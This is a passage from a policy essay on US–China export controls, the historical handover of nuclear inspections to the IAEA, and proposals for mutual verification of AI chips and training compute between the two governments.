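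The Chinese threshold was far lower, however. A foreign-made item could need a Chinese licence if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, whereas the American limit for most destinations is 25 per cent. A Japanese company selling a $2,000 magnet assembly to South Korea would have needed MOFCOM's permission if the assembly contained $2 of those materials. The equivalent American rule would usually apply only if the assembly contained at least $500 of controlled American parts.

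White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* adds that MOFCOM would have refused exports to foreign military users by default and reviewed, case by case, sales for making the most advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses. A foreign chip factory might then have had to tell Beijing who its customers were.

A MOFCOM spokesman presented the notices as a response to diversion and to a new American rule, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). China had also cited American measures as a reason for summoning Nvidia that July.

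### The affiliates rule and the two suspensions

BIS had released that American rule, known as the affiliates rule, on 29 September 2025. Until then, a foreign company's place on the Entity List did not automatically restrict its subsidiaries, so an exporter could often sell to a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The new rule applied the restrictions to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties, as BIS explained in the Federal Register. BIS would add the listed parties' stakes together, so the rule would cover a factory owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 25 per cent by another.

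Under the American 50 per cent rule, BIS did not have to find and list every subsidiary, but exporters had to research who owned their customers. Cui, a Chinese trade-law scholar, notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that the rule also covered companies owned by parties on a separate American list of military users. China's October notices had their own 50 per cent rule.

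Trump responded to those notices by threatening an additional 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each government then suspended its measure as part of a wider trade deal:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Entity List restrictions on companies at least half owned by listed parties | Six notices on rare earths, battery materials, superhard materials and related technology |
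| Announced | 29 September 2025 | 9 October 2025 |
| First suspension | 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 | November 2025 to 10 November 2026 |
| Extension | To 10 January 2027 | To 10 January 2027 |
| Still in force | The Entity List itself and the licence requirements for AI chips | The April 2025 licences for seven rare earths |

BIS had set the affiliates rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, moved the suspension's end date to 10 January 2027. China announced its own two-month extension the same day in a short statement that gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) confirms that China's extension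 covers all six notices and leaves no gap.

China also extended some related suspensions. In April 2025 it had banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that MOFCOM extended its suspension of that ban under an understanding reached in the eighth round of trade talks. Exporters still have to apply for a licence to supply the 16 entities, so MOFCOM no longer refuses these sales automatically but still sees what each entity is buying.

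The American suspension likewise left most checks in place. A subsidiary abroad still needed a licence for advanced AI chips if its parent was headquartered in China, whether or not the parent was on the Entity List. BIS estimated that suspending the affiliates rule for a year would spare exporters 245 licence applications. That figure probably understates the effect on trade, because many suppliers would have dropped a doubtful customer instead of applying.

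### Why neither side needed inspectors

Each government could confirm the other's suspension by reading the official announcement. BIS published its decision in the Federal Register, and MOFCOM also announced its suspension publicly. Secretly continuing to enforce the rules would have made little sense, because exporters would not follow rules they believed were suspended. If officials had blocked a sale anyway, the companies involved would have had good reason to complain.

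The 2025 suspension was a form of reciprocal restraint, in which each side refrained from applying a control as long as the other did the same. Neither side accepted a check on its factories, data centres or licensing records. Reciprocal verification would have required each side to give the other at least one matching right to information it normally keeps private.

However, MOFCOM could keep the October notices suspended and still put pressure on American companies by processing the April licences slowly. BIS could recover part of its suspended rule's effect by adding subsidiaries to the Entity List one at a time. The new listings would be public, but a company waiting four months for magnets can't tell whether officials are punishing its country or have too many applications. To find out, its government would need to know how many applications arrived, how long they took and why officials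 refused any of them. The public terms of the suspensions gave neither government a right to this information.

A promise about AI development would be much harder to confirm from outside. If both governments agreed to cap the computing used to train a model, neither could find out from an official journal whether a developer had exceeded the limit. There would be no blocked exporter to complain, and the developer's own government might want to keep the training run secret.

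### The October 2026 draft on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, less than four weeks before the first suspensions were due to end, MOFCOM and China's science ministry proposed export controls on 40 technologies. The draft would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, according to MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

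According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the proposed bans include technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Design technology for stacked AI chips would need a licence.

According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026), the draft would restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three thresholds: training that took at least 10²⁶ operations, two trillion or more parameters (also called weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. Biden's 2023 order and California's SB 53 also use the 10²⁶ figure. Because American and Chinese officials have picked the same number to identify the largest models, they would have less to argue about if they ever negotiated a limit.

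MOFCOM set out the exemptions in its answers to journalists, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. A Chinese developer could keep serving foreign customers through apps, websites and programming interfaces without a licence. Installing a restricted model locally abroad would count as an export, though the developer could get an automatic licence if it used its own cloud there. Automatic licences would also cover open-source releases and running a company's own computing centres overseas. Technology already in the public domain falls outside the controls.

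南风窗 illustrates the difference with two models. ERNIE 5.0 exceeds two trillion parameters and is closed, so the public-domain exemption doesn't cover it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but its developer has published the weights, so the draft would have little effect on it.

China would therefore not restrict remote use of its models, while a month later the United States restricted remote use of its chips. The two governments are protecting different things. A customer who queries a Chinese model doesn't receive the model itself, but a Chinese developer who rents American chips gets nearly all the benefits of owning them.

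Part of the system has been operating since 16 October, when exporters had to start registering transfers of listed technology before making them, including transfers already begun but not finished. They must identify the recipient, the country, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. The duty applies to licensing or selling the technology abroad and to a foreign party's takeover of its owner. Exporters decide for themselves whether they are covered, so MOFCOM depends on their honesty much as BIS does when an exporter certifies an H200 sale.

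The clause on takeovers probably reflects the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced in December that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. China prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. 南风窗 says the case played an important role in the new controls.

Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not issued a final list by early December, and registration continues until one takes effect.

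### Bargaining material or retaliation

The suspensions are good evidence that matching controls can produce a bargain. Washington had justified the affiliates rule on national-security grounds, yet suspended it about six weeks after issuing it. Malaysia and Singapore had no comparable way to get American rules suspended, because they did not control anything American factories urgently needed. The similarity of the measures may also have helped, since each government had a recent rule that it could suspend with a short notice. But tariffs were part of the same deal, so the two governments may not have suspended their controls solely in exchange for each other's.

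The truce has also survived some strain. BIS released its remote-access rule on 15 November 2026, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. On 24 November China extended a separate pause, on its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi called this "continued goodwill and flexibility". Global Times is a state newspaper, so the remark is better evidence of the signal Beijing wanted to send than of its motives. The extension itself is stronger evidence that the truce is holding, because China could have retaliated by letting the pause expire.

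There are also signs of hardening. The first suspensions lasted a year, but the extensions lasted only two months. During the truce, both governments wrote new controls in addition to the suspended ones. Wendy Cutler, a trade expert quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), warned that the United States might soon retaliate for the AI draft. MOFCOM insisted that the draft was routine and not aimed at any country. That is plausible, since it has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, but the timing also gave Beijing something to bargain with. The Shenzhen meeting was friendly but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new American chip curbs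 to strain the truce further.

New controls seem easier to bargain away than established ones. China suspended its rule on foreign-made goods before it was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, and the United States suspended its affiliates rule after only a few weeks in force. The April licences and the American chip controls stayed in place, and officials and companies had already built procedures around them. If that pattern holds, American end-use checks, which go back decades, will be hard to bargain away. China's threat to restore the October notices also weakens over time, because buyers who expect them to return have a reason to find magnets elsewhere.

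China has so far used its hold over rare earths to get American controls lifted. It could instead ask, for example, to visit American factories that use its magnets, on the same terms BIS wants for visits in China. Washington might refuse and pay more for other supplies, or it might agree to common rules for visits in both countries. China has not publicly made that demand, and until it does, the United States can keep renewing the truce without allowing Chinese inspectors to visit.

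## How nuclear suppliers' checks became international safeguards

The United States has handed its checks on foreign buyers to an international body once before. In the 1950s it supplied nuclear reactors and fuel under agreements that let American officials inspect how buyers used them. During the 1960s it passed much of that work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It later also let the agency inspect some civilian sites in the United States.

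### American inspectors abroad

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in December 1953, offered other countries American nuclear technology for civilian use. The US–Israeli deal of July 1955, *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* (1955), is an early example. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) agreed to lease Israel research-reactor fuel containing up to six kilograms of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Israel promised not to use the fuel for any military purpose, to return it after use, and to report each year on how it ran its reactors. Israel also had to let AEC representatives observe the fuel and the reactor on request, and the agreement gave it no matching right in the United States.

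The AEC described a typical inspection in a paper for Congress, printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965). The American embassy told the host government about three weeks ahead that inspectors were coming. The inspectors compared the country's records with the AEC's, counted the fuel elements, and checked serial numbers if the shipping papers listed them. These steps resemble a BIS visit to a data centre, but the nuclear inspectors also carried a portable gamma-ray instrument. It showed whether an object with the right serial number contained enriched uranium, so it would have exposed a replica of the kind described in the Super Micro indictment.

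These checks covered only what the United States had supplied. In April 1965 an AEC official told the committee that Israel had a second reactor, in the Negev desert, outside the American arrangement. Most outside experts believe Israel used it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons.

### The three-party agreements

American officials had always regarded their own inspections as a stopgap. From 1956 the agreements included a promise to consult about handing the checks over to an international agency. The IAEA was founded the next year, but it had no inspection rules, and India and the Soviet Union opposed giving it a strong inspection role. According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's governing board approved rules for small reactors in January 1961 and extended them to reactors of any size in February 1964. A government could reject any inspector, was entitled to at least a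 week's notice of most visits, and could send its own officials along.

Japan was the first country to make the switch. It signed a three-party agreement with the United States and the IAEA in September 1963.

 Under the text in "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963), the transfer worked as follows:

1. The two governments jointly told the IAEA about each American shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
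2. The agency added the items to a list, unless it replied within 30 days that it could not inspect them.
3. While an item was on the list, the United States suspended its own inspection rights over it and IAEA staff did the checking.
4. If the agency's board found a breach that Japan failed to correct, it could cut off aid and call on the United States to demand its equipment back.

The United States also lost its automatic access to inspection results. The IAEA could not pass on what it learned in Japan without the Japanese government's consent. A State Department official told the Joint Committee that the United States would not receive full reports on inspections in Israel either. It would see what the IAEA gave its board, on which the United States had a permanent seat. The board would get the details of any violation.

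The agreement also put a small duty on the supplier. If Japan used American equipment to produce plutonium and shipped that plutonium to the United States, the Americans could not use it for military purposes and had to let the IAEA inspect it, or an equal amount of other material in its place. The duty did not apply to plutonium that the United States made for itself.

Fischer counts two large reactors and 11 smaller installations on the first Japanese list. By April 1965 the United States had signed three-party agreements covering 12 countries, including Argentina, Iran and South Africa. The IAEA attributes the mid-1960s growth in its inspections to this American decision.

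### Why the buyers and the supplier agreed

Japan had asked for IAEA inspections as early as 1958. According to Fischer, every other American partner objected strongly at first. They knew and got on well with the American inspectors, but an IAEA inspector might come from a hostile country. Israel reportedly feared that unfriendly officials at the agency would embarrass it by proposing one unacceptable inspector after another.

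Kennedy administration officials debated whether to persuade the buyers or coerce them, and generally preferred persuasion. But they had plenty of leverage, because many agreements were about to expire and the buyers still needed American fuel. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told the Joint Committee that the United States had agreed only to short extensions while it was trying to persuade a country to accept IAEA safeguards. Israel got a ten-year extension once it accepted them.

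The United States' reasons are less obvious, since it was giving up inspections it controlled. Seaborg argued that no single country could prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because other countries were starting to sell nuclear technology. He also argued that an international system would be more objective and could prepare the way for wider arms control. The AEC's staff warned that suppliers might compete by offering weaker checks. If a British company could sell a reactor with fewer inspections, an American company would lose the sale or press Washington to relax its terms. Shared inspectors and rules removed much of the incentive to weaken checks, and Britain adopted the same policy.

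The United States made one large exception in 1958, when it let Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European countries, inspect its own members. The IAEA's first director general, an American, protested to Eisenhower, but the president and the State Department cared more about European unity. Fischer writes that the deal kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978.

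### The complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The three-party agreements still covered only particular reactors and fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to place all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspection, whoever had supplied it. It did not require this of the countries it recognised as nuclear-weapon states.

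During the negotiations, Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected to this difference. In *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation describes their worries as largely commercial. These countries feared that inspections might disrupt their power plants and expose their trade secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem.

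President Lyndon Johnson replied on 2 December 1967 that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The bureau credits the offers with helping win over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan said publicly that the offers mattered to them.

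The United States had already accepted international inspections on a small scale. By May 1965 the IAEA had carried out 23 inspections at five American reactors that the government had volunteered, partly to give the inspectors practice. At the Yankee power station in Massachusetts, two of the three inspections were unannounced, and for the last one a single Argentine inspector arrived one morning. No other country had volunteered a reactor by then, and Congressman William Bates told the Joint Committee that he would like "a little quid pro quo".

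### What the American offer allowed

Johnson's offer raised a practical problem because the United States and Britain had as many eligible sites as all the states without nuclear weapons combined, and inspecting every site would have doubled the IAEA's inspection budget. Australia suggested concentrating on sites with advanced designs or those most exposed to international competition. This suited the complaint because the IAEA could spread the commercial burden without visiting every American power station.

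The formal agreement took effect on 9 December 1980, 13 years after Johnson's speech. The United States decides which sites are eligible, and the IAEA chooses among them. Inspectors must follow the same procedures as at similar sites in countries without nuclear weapons. But the United States can remove a site from the list if it becomes connected with national security, and can move nuclear material from a listed site to an unlisted one. The agreement doesn't limit what the United States then does with the material.

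Some of the inspections were still demanding. Between 1983 and 1985, IAEA inspectors had limited unannounced access to the machine halls of a plant in Ohio where the government was developing centrifuges to enrich uranium. Such plants hold some of the most sensitive technology in the industry. The agreement also lets inspectors study especially sensitive designs on American premises, so the documents never have to leave. A data-centre owner worried about protecting its models could ask for the same arrangement.

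### Few inspections at many eligible sites

The first American list had more than 200 sites. In early 1981 the IAEA chose two power reactors and a fuel factory from the list to inspect. It then switched to different sites about every two years until 1988.

By around 2016 the list had grown to about 300 sites, according to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The IAEA had carried out more than 700 inspections since 1981, but at only about 20 of these sites. One site, a government storage site in South Carolina, was then open to regular inspection, and four others only submitted reports.

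Figures for commercial sites are lower still. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, states in *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2020) that the IAEA had inspected 12 of more than 250 sites. Another NRC page gives the number as 13. The IAEA has not chosen a licensed site for inspection since 2010, according to the NRC.

Hibbs (2013), in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*, attributes these low numbers mainly to cost and to how little the IAEA would learn, rather than to American resistance. Inspectors in Japan can give early warning if the country starts to build a bomb. The United States already has thousands of bombs, so other governments learn very little from confirmation that a power station in Ohio has kept all its fuel. Hibbs cites a 1996 estimate that covering all nuclear material in the eight states then thought to have nuclear weapons would take 35,000 inspector-days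 a year, when the IAEA was using 8,200 for its existing work.

### The Additional Protocol

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. The United States signed its own version in June 1998, and it came into force in 2009.

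According to the NRC's *Additional Protocol*, the American text is nearly identical to the standard one, except that it leaves out activities of direct national security significance. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation* says that the United States will not declare these activities or allow inspections of them. It also requires American officials to accompany the inspectors at all times.

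Because of the exception, the protocol in the United States mainly helps the IAEA develop better tools for use elsewhere, NTI (2021) explains, whereas in Japan it helps the agency find hidden nuclear work. Even so, the United States has gone further than some other nuclear powers. It was the first nuclear power to host one of the protocol's extra visits, according to Hiroshima for Peace, while China's and Russia's versions don't provide for such visits.

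### How reciprocal the arrangement was

American companies accepted the same kind of inspectors and procedures as their Japanese and German competitors, which answered the commercial complaint reasonably well. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, four years before the American agreement took effect, so a credible promise of inspections was apparently enough. The sense of unfairness never went away entirely. Hibbs reports that in June 2013 some governments were still asking the IAEA's board for more inspections in the nuclear-weapon states.

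The offer provided almost no check on American weapons, because inspectors could not visit weapons sites or count warheads, and the United States could lawfully take material out of inspection. The main exception came in 1993, when President Clinton offered to place material that the military no longer needed under IAEA inspection. Even those inspections showed only what had happened to the surplus material.

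The buyers gained more from having a say in the rules. In 1970 and 1971, 48 governments took part in an IAEA committee that worked out how NPT inspections would operate. The industrial countries without nuclear weapons persuaded the committee to limit routine visits to agreed points within each plant. Malaysia has had no comparable chance to shape BIS's checks on data centres.

### Where the comparison with chips holds

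Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the nuclear comparison appealing because the most advanced AI depends on scarce, expensive equipment in large, visible buildings. Belfield adds that AI's supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the controlled nuclear goods has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Belfield concedes that the case for the comparison would weaken if developers found ways to train leading models with much less computing power or across many scattered sites.

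Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material because they are separate items that can be counted exactly. A plant that processes used fuel handles it as liquid or powder, and some always sticks to the pipes or escapes measurement. In a 1967 trial in New York State, IAEA inspectors could not account for just under 0.3 per cent of the material. In a plant handling 5,000 kg of plutonium a year, that share would be about 15 kg, nearly enough for two bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb of 8 kg each.

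Small losses also matter less. If an owner diverts 8 per cent of those chips, the buyer gets 800, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Chips also become obsolete within a few years, while plutonium stays usable for thousands.

To make a bomb from reactor fuel, a country has to remove the fuel and process it, which leaves a gap in the accounts of nuclear material. Training a forbidden model leaves no such gap because the chips stay in the data center, so counting them doesn't show how they are used.

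The nuclear system had the advantage of starting small. In June 1964 the IAEA's agreements covered 36 reactors, most of them for research, in 11 countries, and the agency could learn as the industry grew. A chip agency would start with an industry that already has millions of chips, most of them in private hands. The minimum number of chips that triggered monitoring would matter a great deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which would include those at many universities.

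Chip checks also have a different legal basis. The United States could transfer its nuclear inspections because it held them under agreements with other governments, whereas most of its chip checks rest on licences issued to exporters. Malaysia would have to sign an agreement before an international agency could take over the inspection of the data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and no government has yet asked it to do so.

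### Suppliers and rivals

The concentrated supply that Belfield describes gives the United States even more leverage over buyers than it had in the 1960s, but less reason to share control of chip checks. Washington gave up its nuclear inspections partly because it feared that other suppliers would undercut them, whereas few companies can now match Nvidia. Washington could have more reason to share control if Chinese chips become good enough to give Malaysia a real choice.

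The greatest difference is whom the checks are aimed at. The Soviet Union opposed IAEA inspections until June 1963, then abruptly began to support them. Fischer thinks the main reason was fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, though better relations after the Cuban missile crisis and regret at having helped China towards a bomb also played a part. From then on, both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and in the IAEA committee of 1970 they argued together for strong inspection rights.

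International safeguards did not require the United States or the Soviet Union to open its own weapons programme. In 1965, an American official told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the IAEA had never carried out an inspection behind the Iron Curtain. Soviet and American inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites only in 1988, under a separate treaty between the two governments.

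American chip controls are aimed mainly at China, so asking China to support checks that enforce them would be like asking the Soviet Union in 1963 to support inspections designed to keep reactors out of Soviet hands. China has accepted international inspectors when a supplier insisted. Hibbs notes that the IAEA inspects a uranium enrichment plant there because Russia made inspection a condition of supplying it. But Russia was willing to sell China the plant, whereas the United States is trying to withhold its best chips.

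The United States and China may still share an interest in keeping large amounts of computing power away from terrorists or unstable governments. An agency modelled on the IAEA could help by inspecting data centres in third countries, and American companies could volunteer some of their own sites for inspection to show that the burden was fair. The two governments would have to negotiate separately over what they would show each other.

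## Proposals to turn export checks into mutual checks

Researchers have drafted plans for how the United States and China could check each other's AI chips. Like export enforcement, these plans start with locating and counting chips. They also call for access to American data centres and for ways to find out what the chips compute. In 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on AI where they could discuss such plans, but neither has mentioned any of them in its public statements.

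### Designs that start from counting chips

Avellar and Grunewald make the most direct proposal for building on export enforcement. They chose methods that BIS could introduce within about a year, and they argue that using them on exports would test them for later international agreements. To save money, they would combine the methods. Chips would answer timed location checks continuously, auditors would hold an occasional video inspection, and inspectors would visit only high-risk buyers or sites where something looked wrong. They also connect smuggling to future treaties, because a diverted chip is hard to track or recover.

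This proposal is not reciprocal, because BIS, the exporter or an auditor accredited by BIS would run every check. Exports may also be too easy a test of whether the checks would work under a treaty. A Malaysian data-centre owner that cheats has limited technical means and risks losing its supply of chips, whereas a treaty's checks would have to work against a government with intelligence services and its own chip engineers.

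*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes an opponent of that kind and suggests two ways to establish where the chips are. Inspectors could start immediately, without new technology, by counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, chips could report their own location through timed replies, so owners would not have to host inspectors. But Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first, so that nobody can extract their private keys.

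Some proponents of mutual checks would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and advances in distributed training increasingly allow a model to be trained across many separate buildings. They also point out that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, which makes an agreement easier to reach because fewer governments have to take part. If they are right, BIS is helping to prepare for a treaty, even if it does not want one.

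Baker and colleagues group their methods for checking what the chips are doing into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. One layer is national intelligence, which lets a country look for hidden data centres without the other side's consent. But its findings are harder to prove to third parties, and spying on a partner is more hostile than an agreed visit.

The most ambitious design is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent the development of AI much smarter than humans until it is safe. The United States and China would lead the treaty's governing council. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Their police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using supply records, compulsory reports, power consumption, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. Owners would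 move the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory, and members would use export controls to prevent the spread of chips and the means of making them.

These limits are far stricter than BIS's. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored site would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The 760 or so that a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without an American licence would take 38 days. The draft's supporters admit that the political will for it does not exist, and that it would give up the American lead in AI, hurt industry and possibly leak sensitive information. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative could be human extinction, but a government that doesn't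 share that fear is unlikely to do so.

### What a mutual version would need

A mutual inventory would have to include the chips that American export records leave out, both those used in the United States and those made in China. Huawei's chips would need keys and a register like Nvidia's, and someone would have to check the register against production.

The US government can find out how many chips Nvidia has sold but can only estimate Huawei's output, and the reverse is true for China. The two governments could exchange production records and check them against chipmakers' orders for memory and other parts. A chipmaker that declared 600,000 chips but had bought enough memory for a million would have to explain the difference.

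The two sides would also need to know how the chips are used. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its chips' work and shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, reaching it would take H100s about 70 million chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If it can prove that 60 million were spent answering customers' questions, the remaining 27.6 million are too few. But three such sites would together have 83 million unexplained hours, enough for a forbidden run, so the verifier has to add up the accounts for the whole country.

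Proving those 60 million hours is difficult. A verifier could re-run a random sample of the recorded jobs and compare the results, but this requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

They are more optimistic about limiting how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips, which inspectors could check without seeing any code. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. Text takes up little space, so a group limited to one megabyte a second could still answer thousands of users. But training a model across many groups requires the groups to exchange updates to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full update is two million megabytes and would take 23 days to send. Training needs many thousands of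 updates. The limit would become less reliable if developers learned to train with much smaller or much less frequent exchanges.

Because each side distrusts the other's hardware, Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs of chips' security features and developing ways to compare a scan of a finished chip with its design, which would help to reveal hidden additions. Another option is to attach devices that engineers from both countries have examined. This could work for chips already in use, and it would not require the Chinese government to trust Nvidia's keys or the American government to trust Huawei's.

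Some versions of these devices would do more than measure. One that Scher and Thiergart discuss could control which other chips a chip communicates with, and its enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A Chinese owner could see this as similar to the remote off switch that China's internet regulator suspected in the H20. Baker and colleagues advise caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A device that can only take measurements would be even easier to accept.

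BIS could not be the only recipient of the results, because Beijing would assume it was using them to find targets for new controls. A joint office could receive them instead and tell each government only whether a site matched its declaration. That would limit how much each country could learn about where the other's data centres are. Inspectors would still learn the addresses of the sites they visited, which is one reason to start with well-known commercial ones.

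Finally, each government has to gain something it values. Washington would learn about chips in China that its licences and inspectors don't cover, and Beijing would get its first verified information about computing power in the United States. A government that didn't intend to limit its own AI development would gain much less and might see the arrangement mainly as a chance to spy.

### A staged exchange

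Scher and colleagues propose building up to their full agreement in stages. A much smaller exchange between the United States and China could look like this:

1. **Declared sites.** Each government names five large commercial data centres and declares the owner, location, and number and model of chips at each.
2. **Joint tests.** Engineers from both countries build a small cluster in a third country, using American and Chinese chips. For a year they take turns trying to defeat each other's checks by moving chips, copying keys, substituting replicas and disguising training runs.
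3. **Sampled inspections.** Each government sends inspectors to the other's five sites at short notice to check a random sample of chips, using the methods that did best in the tests. A joint office reports whether each site matches its declaration.

Smuggling complicates declarations, which otherwise look easy. If China declared a site that held smuggled Nvidia chips, BIS could use their serial numbers to trace the seller and perhaps the smuggler. China would therefore offer only sites without such chips, or demand a promise that American officials would not use the declarations to enforce export law. Congress would probably see that promise as an amnesty. The American chemical inspections are a partial precedent because they exclude environmental and workplace-safety officials, but that exclusion protects American companies rather than people who smuggle goods to a rival.

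The joint tests would be useful even if the inspections never took place, because both countries would learn how the tools fail. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export, so the American participants might need licences. They could reduce this problem by using H200s, which BIS already licenses for sale to China. A harder problem is that neither side would want to reveal its best method of cheating, since the other would then fix the weakness. A tool that passed the tests might therefore still fail against a method that one side had kept secret.

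Inspectors could probably do their part well, since checking a few dozen chips at each of ten sites is a modest job. The chemical inspections suggest that American law could allow it if Congress agreed. Good results would show that the ten declarations were accurate.

Mutual checks would not show that either country was respecting a limit on training. A hidden cluster of 30,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 98 days. Smugglers took an estimated 15 times as many chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and American companies could set aside 30,000 without Beijing knowing. To verify a limit, the two governments would also need production records, intelligence and a right to visit undeclared sites. Both would probably resist the visits most.

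### The case for acting alone

The United States already has the legal authority to run its own checks, and BIS can change them quickly without China's agreement. By contrast, the US agreement to accept nuclear inspections took effect 13 years after President Johnson offered to allow them. At that pace, most of today's chips would be obsolete before an AI treaty took effect.

Supporters can also argue that controls give China a reason to negotiate. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead in AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent has an interest in crediting American policy, but if he is right, offering to relax the controls before the talks produce anything would waste that bargaining advantage.

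Scher and Thiergart concede that the United States might not need an agreement if strong export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead. The federal government could then regulate the most advanced AI at home without worrying, at least in the short term, that someone else would build it first.

Acting alone also protects secrets, because every foreign inspector at an American data centre is a potential spy. Perhaps the best argument for it, though, is that China could cheat. BIS starts from American exporters' records of what they shipped, whereas a treaty would start from a Chinese declaration that American officials could only partly check. An American government that distrusted China would be safer with no agreement than with one it couldn't verify, because if China lied and the United States complied, the United States could lose its lead while believing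 that both countries were holding back.

### What the other side can answer

Despite their speed and legal authority, the checks don't cover chips that China makes for itself or models that Chinese companies have already trained. The American lead may also be too short to rely on. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped advanced AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both can be roughly right, because Chinese developers have been able to import, rent or smuggle American chips. The lead in models matters more for regulating AI safely at home.

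Controls may also use up the leverage that their supporters value. Chinese state media and commentators argue that more curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). They have reason to want Washington to believe this, and China would probably want its own chip industry anyway. But Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chips. Once China no longer wants American chips, the United States can't offer them in return for inspections.

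The risk to secrets is a good reason to keep inspectors away from models and training data, but a weaker reason to refuse a count of chips. No proposal relies solely on declarations, which China could falsify. American intelligence agencies would keep looking for hidden data centres, and a declaration would give them a specific claim to test. If they found an unexpected cluster in western China, it would be evidence of a breach, whereas at present they would have no promise to compare it with.

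A less discussed danger is that the United States will discredit the tools by using them as weapons. If buyers come to see location checks as Washington's way of deciding whom to punish, they will have reason to choose chips without them or learn to fake the replies. China could then use any successful trick to cheat on a treaty. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025, it cited American demands for tracking as grounds for suspicion, before any such requirement existed.

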